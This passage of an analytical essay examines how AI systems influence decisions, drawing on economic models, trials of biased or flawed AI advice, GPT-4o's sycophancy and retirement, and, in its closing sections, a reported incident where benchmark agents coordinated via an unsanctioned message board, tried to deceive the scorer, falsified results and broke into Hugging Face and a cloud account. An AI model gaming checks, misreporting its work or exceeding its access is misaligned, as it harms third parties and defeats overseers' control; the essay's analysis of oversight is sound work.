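One refusal is also weak evidence that later attempts will fail. Suppose that maintainers catch 95% of such pull requests. An agent that tried 20 projects would have a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.95²⁰), and if maintainers caught 99%, the chance would still be 18%. These figures assume that the projects decide independently. In practice, a public warning on one project can alert the others, and GitHub can remove the account. But an agent can make further attempts with little effort, and each one takes up a volunteer's time.

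In AISI's case, the ordinary practice of limiting access to what a task requires would have greatly reduced the need for vigilance. The agents had internet access because they needed to download tools, which does not require opening accounts, sending files to strangers or posting on GitHub. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

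An agent like MJ Rathbun is harder to restrict because contributing to open-source projects requires posting to them. Its operator could have taken away its blog, or held each blog post until someone had read it, without stopping it from fixing bugs. But the agent could still have answered a maintainer's refusal with a 1,100-word comment on the pull request.

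## Experiments on people who act on AI advice

Both agents in the open-source cases needed a maintainer to accept something, but an agent that gives advice can affect a decision without asking for anything. Suppose the company takes away its purchasing agent's power to spend and leaves it with read-only access to supplier catalogues and past invoices. The agent now recommends a supplier for each order, and a buyer with signing power decides. If the buyer nearly always follows its recommendations, the agent still in effect chooses where the money goes.

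### The right to decide and control of the decision

Economists have studied this situation in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The buyer has formal authority over each order, much as Miller's Alice has permission to write to the file, but the agent may have real authority.

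In their model, a principal and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike at first. Some would do serious damage, so neither wants to pick blindly. The principal finds out what every project is worth with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The subordinate does so with probability e. An informed principal picks the best project. An uninformed one approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because the proposal is better on average than doing nothing. If the best project would earn the principal B, the subordinate's favourite earns a fraction α of that on average. The principal's expected profit, before the cost of any research, is

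expected profit = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose the buyer researches one order in five properly (E = 0.2), the agent knows the market for nine orders in ten (e = 0.9), and α is 0.8. The buyer then makes the real decision on 20% of orders and follows the agent's recommendation on 72%. Nobody knows enough to place the other 8%. The company earns about 78% of the best possible profit, compared with 20% if the buyer refused to follow advice. Signing without research is therefore sensible, even though the agent's preferences differ somewhat from the company's.

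In the model, becoming informed about an order is worth (1 − αe) × B to the buyer, or 28% of B with these numbers. If a better agent raised e to 1 and α to 0.95, it would be worth only 5% of B. A busy buyer would reasonably check less, and would then be less likely to notice if the recommendations got worse. Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency have the same effect. For example, company directors who take no interest until the annual report usually have time only to approve it.

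Employers benefit from this loss of control because staff work harder on proposals they expect the boss to accept. An AI agent probably doesn't need that encouragement, so a company may lose less by closely checking its agent's work than by closely checking its employees' work.

An uninformed buyer also has some control. Aghion and Tirole mention a case in which one of the subordinate's options would lose the principal money, so the principal can withhold approval until the subordinate provides verifiable evidence that rules out that option. Similarly, a buyer who can't compare ten suppliers can still insist on seeing a written quote before approving a purchase.

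### An adviser that endorses too many projects

An adviser can also benefit from advising a decision-maker who fully understands its motives. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), using the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. The same example works if the judge is replaced by a manager who funds projects.

The manager has 100 proposals and knows that 30 are good, but not which ones. The manager funds a project if it is at least 50% likely to be good, so without advice nothing gets funded. An adviser who identified the good projects would get 30 funded. But suppose the adviser wants as many funded as possible. It endorses all 30 good projects and 3/7 of the 70 bad ones, which adds another 30. The chance that an endorsed project is good is then

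30 ÷ (30 + 3/7 × 70) = 50%

That is just enough for the manager to fund all 60. The manager knows that only 30 projects are good, knows how the adviser chooses, and does the arithmetic correctly.

The manager also gains nothing from the advice. Without it, the manager rejects all 100 projects, which is the right decision for the 70 bad ones. With it, the manager funds the 30 good projects and 30 bad ones and rejects the other 40, so 70 decisions are still right. The manager would do better by committing in advance to fund only projects that are at least 75% likely to be good, if that were possible. The adviser could then recommend no more than 10 bad projects along with the 30 good ones, and the manager would be right 90 times out of 100. The commitment would be hard to keep, because the manager would still want to fund a project with a 60% chance of being good.

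The result assumes that the adviser commits to a rule the manager knows, and that the adviser can't distort or hide what the rule produces in a particular case. In the original example, the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of the investigation. An adviser who could decide case by case would endorse all 100 projects. The manager would know this, ignore the endorsements and fund nothing.

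*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies the intermediate case, in which the official rule produces the report only some of the time and an interested party chooses it otherwise. In the funding example, the adviser could still get 60 projects funded if the rule applied at least four times in seven and was strict enough to offset the endorsements given when it didn't apply. If the rule applied less often, the manager would fund nothing.

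An AI adviser may satisfy the assumption better than a person. An operator can run the same model with the same instructions on a few hundred past projects, count how many bad ones it endorses, and tell the manager. Without such a test, a manager may think an endorsed project has a 90% chance of being good when the chance is 40%, and will then fund projects that should be rejected. In a LessWrong post also called *Bayesian persuasion*, an economist doubts that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most practical cases. The funding example needs only two states, good and bad, but the manager still has to know the 30% and the 3/7, and I expect few managers to know either.

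### Biased recommendations in hiring

The models assume that people follow advice when it is in their interest. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington and Indiana University tested what people do when the advice favours one racial group. They recruited people in the United States online and analysed 1,526 hiring decisions by 528 of them.

For each decision, participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good work histories. The fifth was unqualified. Participants chose once without help and then three times with recommendations presented as coming from an AI system. The researchers had in fact generated these recommendations according to a set pattern. They took the moderate level of bias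 from tests in which three real language models ranked résumés.

Participants had to pick three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group. The results below are for the better-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
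| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| No white candidates | 0% | 9% |

For the low-paid jobs, participants favoured white candidates 85% of the time when the AI recommended only them, and 14% of the time when it recommended none.

The candidates were equally good, so someone with four minutes and no strong preference lost nothing in any single decision by using the recommendation to break the tie. The discrimination appears only when the decisions are added up, and each participant made only four, too few to see it. Recruiters who saw a clear difference between candidates might resist the recommendations more. The participants also had little at stake, and many had little or no hiring experience.

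Distrusting the AI didn't reliably protect people from its influence. Among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, those it advised to interview no white candidates for a well-paid job were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates than those who got no recommendation. This estimate comes from an exploratory analysis, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

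If the buyer behaved like these participants when choosing between two equally good suppliers, a recommendation from an agent with no permission to spend money would raise one supplier's chance of getting the order from 49% to 90%. On a $50,000 order, that would shift about $20,500 on average to the recommended supplier.

The finding matters for hiring because employers rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. They also tested a remedy by having half of the participants take an implicit association test before choosing. The test measures how quickly someone connects racial groups with high or low status. Taking it seemed to shift choices by about 13 points towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically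 significant. The test also addresses participants' own stereotypes, but those who chose without AI showed no significant racial preference, so a remedy would have to make people rely less on the recommendations.

### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

In medicine, researchers can measure the effect of following bad advice by checking diagnoses for errors. Psychologists call the underlying problem automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines it as accepting automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them, and traces the idea to aviation research.

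*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other half received the recommendations unchanged. Three other doctors scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

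The doctors with unchanged advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a plausible range of 8 to 20. The flawed advice also reduced how often doctors put the right diagnosis first, from 90.5% to 76.1%. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

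This trial was small. Its registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, six more than the results cover. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that it can be. It describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice made them less accurate than they had been alone.

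Experience only partly protects people from wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Ten correct suggestions were evidently enough for most of the radiologists to trust the system over what they could see, far fewer than the 500 tasks in the purchasing example.

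The advice doesn't have to be eloquent either. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart recordings in which software had wrongly diagnosed an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. Unlike the AI persuaders that beat the debaters, this software gave a label without an argument. People may follow such labels simply because checking takes time.

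### Second opinions and explanations

If people can't tell good advice from bad, marking the doubtful cases might help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (December 2025) set out a protocol for testing this with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The resulting trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, involved 72 doctors with AI training. They again diagnosed six cases, three of which came with recommendations containing deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other was also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and saw a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating of three language models from different families.

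The doctors who had these cues scored 7.6 points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. That is a useful improvement for an inexpensive measure, but the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, which gave other models a good chance of spotting them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, models trained on similar material may make the same one, and the traffic light may be green. Claude Code's classifier and its human testers overlapped in a similar way, and combining them caught few additional commands. The trial tested both cues together, so the traffic light's separate contribution is unknown.

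Explanations are another remedy, with mixed results so far. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats in an experiment with radiologists. According to HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, 101 radiologists in the United States each assessed 20 real cases. Advice with step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow a wrong answer. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

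I suspect much depends on whether the reader can check the steps. A radiologist told that a lesion has a certain shape can look at the scan, but a buyer told that a supplier is financially sound may have nothing to check the claim against. If so, the buyer will find the longer explanation more convincing without being better informed.

### When people should follow the advice

Despite these findings, people should probably listen to AI more in many cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors with access to GPT-4 to doctors with only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the figures. The 50 doctors had an hour for up to six cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than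 the doctors without it. A doctor who copied its answers would have done much better than one who combined them with personal judgment.

That model is now several generations old, and better models strengthen the argument. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 did modestly improve doctors' performance, and work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have had AI training. The Pakistani trial also supports this, since trained doctors given sound advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time.

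The harm from relying on an adviser also depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, and a wrong suggestion lowered inexperienced readers' accuracy by 60 points, for an average loss of 18 points. If only 5% of suggestions had been wrong and readers had relied on them just as much, the loss would have been 3 points. Most experiments include many wrong suggestions because researchers would otherwise need far more participants to detect the effect, so the results exaggerate the harm from reliance in ordinary use.

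Doctors may also defer to AI less at work than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients, in which researchers looked for traces of the chatbot's assessments in doctors' notes. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that doctors did not adopt the assessments directly. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot had mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

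A company can go wrong by looking at the average, since Aghion and Tirole's buyer may have stopped checking by the time the largest contract comes up. The company could ask its buyer to follow the agent on routine orders and research the few large ones independently. This would preserve most of the benefit, as long as the buyer formed a view of the large orders before reading the agent's recommendation.

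### Advice in ordinary conversations

In experiments, researchers have to plant the bad advice, so the results don't show how often something similar happens in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by analysing 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Most users wanted help with ordinary tasks, and about 40% of the conversations concerned software.

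The four researchers, two of them from Anthropic, looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which someone ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely shows a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a conversation had severe potential for distorted action if the user handed over many personal decisions to Claude. Some users asked for the exact wording of every message to a romantic partner and when to send it.

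The most common kind of severe case, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rate of moderate or severe potential of any kind was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% in those about health, and below 1% in those about software.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user acting on a false belief or returning to express regret. They found distorted beliefs of this kind in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%, about one in 5,500. At the latter rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 18,000 involving distorted actions. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude later wrote things like "it wasn't me".

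These percentages are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice often won't go back and tell the chatbot. Claude models did the classification, and more than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but that is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. The study also counts only harmful influence, so it leaves out someone who asks Claude which laptop to buy and happily buys it. The share of conversations in which advice settles a decision must be far higher.

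Among conversations on which users had submitted feedback, those with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The kind of people who submit feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust Claude more. They found that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, possibly because people like being agreed with or sincerely want someone else to decide.

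### Error, bias and steering

None of this research shows an AI seeking influence. Researchers wrote the errors into the advice given to doctors and deliberately biased the hiring recommendations. In the Claude conversations, distorted beliefs came mostly from Claude agreeing too readily with what users already thought, and users often pressed for more. The experiments measure how much people rely on AI advice, which determines how much damage an adviser could do if its advice were bad for any reason.

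A model could still come to behave much like Kamenica and Gentzkow's adviser without any intention to steer. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and Sharma and colleagues found that a model built to predict such ratings sometimes scored the more disempowering of two answers higher, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Managers enjoy hearing that their projects are good, so a model trained on their approval might learn to endorse 3/7 of the bad ones. The company would then lose as much money as if the model had planned it.

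The cause does matter when the company tries to fix the problem. A second opinion on large orders will catch some occasional errors, but a bias that consistently favors one supplier is hard to detect in a handful of decisions. Suppose two suppliers are equally good, and the agent recommends one of them three times out of four, about the level of the moderate bias in the hiring study. An unbiased agent would produce a split at least that uneven in five out of eight sets of four orders, so a buyer who places only four orders has no reason to be suspicious. Over 40 orders, an unbiased agent would produce a split of 30 to 10 or worse only about once in 450 times. Keeping a log of all recommendations therefore lets the company find a bias that individual buyers would miss.

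An adviser that deliberately steered people might pass any test it recognised, as with the practice contracts. Even if an adviser consistently preferred one supplier on real orders, that wouldn't show whether it had a motive or had picked up a habit in training.

Wilson and colleagues could measure how much the recommendations changed people's choices because every participant had first chosen without one. A company can do the same by having its buyers record a choice on one order in ten before they see what the agent recommends. If the buyers then change their minds in most of the cases where their choice differs from the recommendation, the agent has more influence over the company's spending than one would expect from its read-only access.

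## How users' attachment brought back GPT-4o

People who use an AI model every day may grow fond of it and object when its developer wants to replace it. This happened in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested, and within a week OpenAI had restored GPT-4o for all paying users. GPT-4o had no permission to assign itself servers, but it kept a share of OpenAI's computing capacity for another six months, largely because customers wanted it.

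### Training on approval

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. In training, the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. OpenAI then tests a promising version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings and how much they use it.

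An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, a tendency to please that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI believes several changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The user ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

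To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and gets a thumbs-up from 85%. If quality makes up 70% of the total score and the thumbs-up rate makes up 30%, the honest answer wins by 0.81 to 0.745. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.775 to 0.75, and training will push the model towards flattery even though nobody wanted that.

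Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the users in the trial liked it, and OpenAI released the update. The company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout, and called the launch the wrong decision.

So the users who protested in August were not defending the sycophantic version. The April episode shows that training on approval can change a model's manner, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's ordinary warmth came from such training. Approval probably contributed, since OpenAI lists it among its usual training signals and used it to decide which versions to launch.

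### Removal and return

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 7 August. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that GPT-5 would replace them all so that users would not have to pick a model for each task. The next day, Willison's *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) described the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint on ChatGPT's Reddit forum. Some people also cancelled their subscriptions, according to Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025).

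Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly gave way. In a post on 8 August, which Willison reproduced, he announced that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o and that OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer older models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by 13 August the model was back in the menu by default for all paying users. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again.

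Sam Altman explained the reversal in a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that withdrawing models users depended on for their work had been a mistake. He later told reporters that OpenAI had expected nearly everyone to welcome the upgrade. He also put the share of users with an unhealthy relationship with ChatGPT at "way under" 1%, according to Fortune (2025). With hundreds of millions of users, even 0.1% would be hundreds of thousands of people.

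### What the protesters wanted

Researchers have studied the protest mainly through posts on the social network X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

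Many people also resented having no say. Of the 31 posts that described the change in words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) made demands about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The group is small, but the result suggests that OpenAI might have faced a milder protest if it had kept the old model available for a few months.

How much attachment researchers find depends heavily on whose posts they read. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) found attachment in 78% of 74 Japanese posts from the first two days but only 38% of 76 English ones. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the model's style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A language model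 classified the posts, and Wu has not finished checking how reliable the classifications are.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment of the new model's abilities. The counts only partly support this, since many people complained about quality or about their work. They had some reason to complain. Altman admitted that a fault on launch day had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" than it was.

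None of these studies surveyed ChatGPT users in general. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270, which posted about ten times each. The studies show that attachment was one of the protesters' main motives, but not how much it influenced OpenAI compared with the complaints about quality and choice.

### Why a small group could prevail

A company can have good reason to give in to a small group of paying customers. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50,000 subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan would cancel if they lost GPT-4o, and keeping the model running for them would cost an extra $400,000 a month. OpenAI would lose $1 million a month in subscriptions without the model, so restoring it would be profitable, whatever OpenAI thought of the subscribers' reasons. OpenAI did restore the model only for paying users. Free users may have been just as attached to it, but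 they had no subscription to cancel.

The computing capacity was valuable too. Altman said that August, in remarks quoted by Futurism, "We're out of GPUs", the chips that run the models. OpenAI has not disclosed how many GPUs GPT-4o used after its return. Bringing it back may have required only a modest number of extra chips, because its users would otherwise have put their questions to GPT-5, and OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for software developers through its API, which lets other programs call a model.

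Bringing back GPT-4o may also have harmed users. Wu notes that OpenAI had said GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. If OpenAI was right, customer pressure kept a model in service that was worse for users in this respect. Naito argues that attachment can make later safety changes commercially or politically damaging for developers, and warns that they may keep old models running for longer than they should.

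In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Users had won back the option to select GPT-4o, but they did not always get its replies in the conversations where they may have wanted them most.

### The retirement

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to other models, and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Newer models had since improved in these areas, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

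The group was larger than that percentage suggests. It amounts to 100,000 people a day for every 100 million users, and it leaves out anyone who used the model only on weekends. If the total includes people on the free plan, who could not choose GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher. The announcement gives no figure for August, so it doesn't show how far use had fallen. Some people may also have stopped choosing GPT-4o because ChatGPT kept switching them to another model.

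Protest did not save the model a second time, although Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement. In the invented example, if better replacements cut likely cancellations from 50,000 to 10,000, OpenAI would lose only $200,000 a month by retiring the model and would save $400,000. That would be true even if the remaining users were as devoted and as loud as ever.

OpenAI may have had other reasons. Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup* reports that 13 consolidated lawsuits included allegations that GPT-4o had isolated users, reinforced delusions and, in the worst cases, encouraged people who were suicidal. These allegations are not proof of what the model did, and OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits in its announcement. Wu also quotes an OpenAI employee who wrote in November that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon.

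Business customers could still use GPT-4o until 3 April in custom assistants they had already built, and developers could still reach a version of it through the API. But four days after the retirement, OpenAI withdrew the API version that was kept in step with ChatGPT's. The newest fixed version it still offered was from November 2024. Some users had already begun building substitutes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

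The case therefore suggests that influence through attachment can be temporary, at least when few users are attached and the company has a good replacement. It is much weaker evidence about the influence of a model that a tenth of subscribers would miss. The users' preferences also outlasted the model. OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people adjust warmth and enthusiasm and choose styles such as "Friendly".

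### No sign that the model tried to stay

There is no evidence that GPT-4o sought to be kept, or that it encouraged anyone to protest. Customer demand keeps many products on sale, including products that can't want anything. A supermarket that drops a popular biscuit, for example, may get angry letters.

Unlike a biscuit, a chatbot talks to each customer, and its maker can adjust its manner in response to millions of ratings. OpenAI used customers' reactions to train its models, to decide which versions to launch, and to decide how long to keep offering GPT-4o. A model that users like will tend to do well at all three stages, even if it has no aims of its own. The later stages also do little to correct mistakes made in training, because a manner that wins undeserved approval there will probably win it again in trials and in the usage figures.

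Reviewers of GPT-4o's access would have found nothing to correct. Users rated answers, complained and cancelled subscriptions, and OpenAI's managers changed which models appeared in a menu, all of which they were entitled to do. Even a strict daily spending cap would have made no difference, because OpenAI could still have kept running the model for as long as it liked.

The same could happen on a smaller scale with the purchasing agent. If its buyers enjoy working with it, they may resist a cheaper or more accurate replacement, and their satisfaction ratings will seem to justify keeping it. Before relying on those ratings, the company could check whether the orders that buyers rated highly were good. This problem differs from buyers following the agent's advice too readily, since a buyer may be fond of an agent and still overrule it.

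### Retirement and emotional reliance since then

OpenAI now gives longer notice before retiring some models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in May 2026 it gave users 90 days' notice for its reasoning model o3 and 30 days' for GPT-4.5. GPT-4o had received 15 days in January, even though OpenAI had given about three months' notice for GPT-5. After a retirement, existing conversations continue automatically on a newer model. Enterprise and education customers can also temporarily switch some older models back on while they adapt.

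A longer notice period lets people move their work and get used to a replacement, but it also gives them more time to organise. Naito recommends gradual rollouts with a short period when both models are available, which would at least let users compare them before deciding whether they have lost anything.

OpenAI has also tried to make harmful attachment less likely. After the April episode, it promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. In October 2025, it added a section to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to discourage language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. These policies don't show how well the models comply. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said in February 2026 that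 the company regards emotional attachment to AI as inevitable.

Sycophancy remains hard to remove at other companies too. Anthropic research from 2026, quoted by Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality, subjects on which people may especially welcome agreement.

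## Agents with separate permissions that work together

Suppose the company replaces its purchasing agent with forty instances, which are running copies of the same model, each with its own task and credentials. Each instance serves one office and may spend $25 a day. Together they can spend $1,000, although each one's limit is far below the old cap of $500. An aggregate limit of $200 prevents this, because the payment system will refuse further orders once the forty instances have spent that much between them.

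The payment system can enforce this limit only if it knows which agents belong together. If four departments each registered ten of the forty instances as a separate group with its own $200 limit, the instances could spend $800 in total. The budgets in *Right to History* avoid this problem for agents that other agents create, because each new budget comes out of an existing one. But when employees start agents separately, someone has to assign them to a group. An aggregate limit also makes the instances compete for the same $200. Eight of them could spend it all by mid-morning and leave the other 32 unable to buy supplies for their offices.

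Spending caps don't limit the information that agents share. Suppose forty instances of an agent each handle ordering for one office and have permission to read only that office's contracts. If the other 39 send one instance summaries of their contracts, it will know what every supplier charges every office. Instances can also share what they discover while working. Suppose each has a 2% chance of finding a loophole in the ordering rules. If they keep their findings to themselves, an average of 0.8 instances will know about the loophole. If any instance that finds it tells the rest, there is a 55% chance (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) that all forty will know, or an average of about 22 instances. The 55% figure would be lower if copies of one model tend to look in the same places.

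### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through a specified flaw. The agent proves its success by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 of them came to work together.

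The agents had permission to install software packages from an internal service. Nobody had designed that service to keep its users apart, and agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another there without any new credential. The main message board began late on 8 July, when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, the total had passed 70,000 messages and files.

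About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so the founder sent the newcomer its notes and let it take over the research. OpenAI had limited how long each agent could work, but the work could continue as long as some agent had budget left. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was active, and other agents passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with the newcomer.

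Most of this work aimed to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check. If so, the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without spending the next few days trying to deceive the scorer.

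METR judges that the group still reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time to work. The clearest example is learning about the scorer. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe how the answer is scored. But an agent that was about to submit could arrange for others that were still running to learn something about the scoring afterwards. One such attempt revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

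### The attack on Hugging Face

Some agents thought they might find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, it exploited a flaw in the company's servers and shared its discovery. Hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to join in, and about 700 took part in total. They ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and obtained private data. Many stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR does not know, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

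The attack was a breach in the ordinary sense, because the agents used other people's credentials and exploited security flaws. OpenAI had not sanctioned the message board, but the board was not itself a breach. It did make the attack much larger, because without it the agent that found the credentials would have had to continue alone. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined the attack.

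Some of the earlier work on the board also involved breaches. On 9 July, agents gained control of a cloud customer's rented computing environment, which gave them easier access to the internet. At least 96 of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified results of the agents' own actions, though all the cases it found were small tests. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they discussed tampering with transcripts, they meant to fool the scorer.

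Events before the incident suggest that fixing a breach does not necessarily stop agents from coordinating. In late June, an agent gained administrator access to the package service, where agents were already leaving messages. OpenAI began a security investigation after the agents' heavy use of the service caused an outage on 4 July. It told METR that it had dealt with the flaw that gave the agent administrator access, and it moved to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. Experiments restarted on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were exchanging messages again. OpenAI had removed the administrator access, which no agent was supposed to have, but the agents sent messages using a permission they needed for their work.

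The outage also shows that an operator might look at the shared service, where the agents' total use was easier to notice than each agent's share. The roughly 63,000 messages on the later board come to about 50 per agent over five days, which a limit on each agent's messages might have allowed. The files took up far more space than the messages. Parisel's map of a company's agents would probably not have shown the connection, because it includes an arrow between two agents only if their permissions differ by enough, and these agents had much the same permissions.

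### What METR could check

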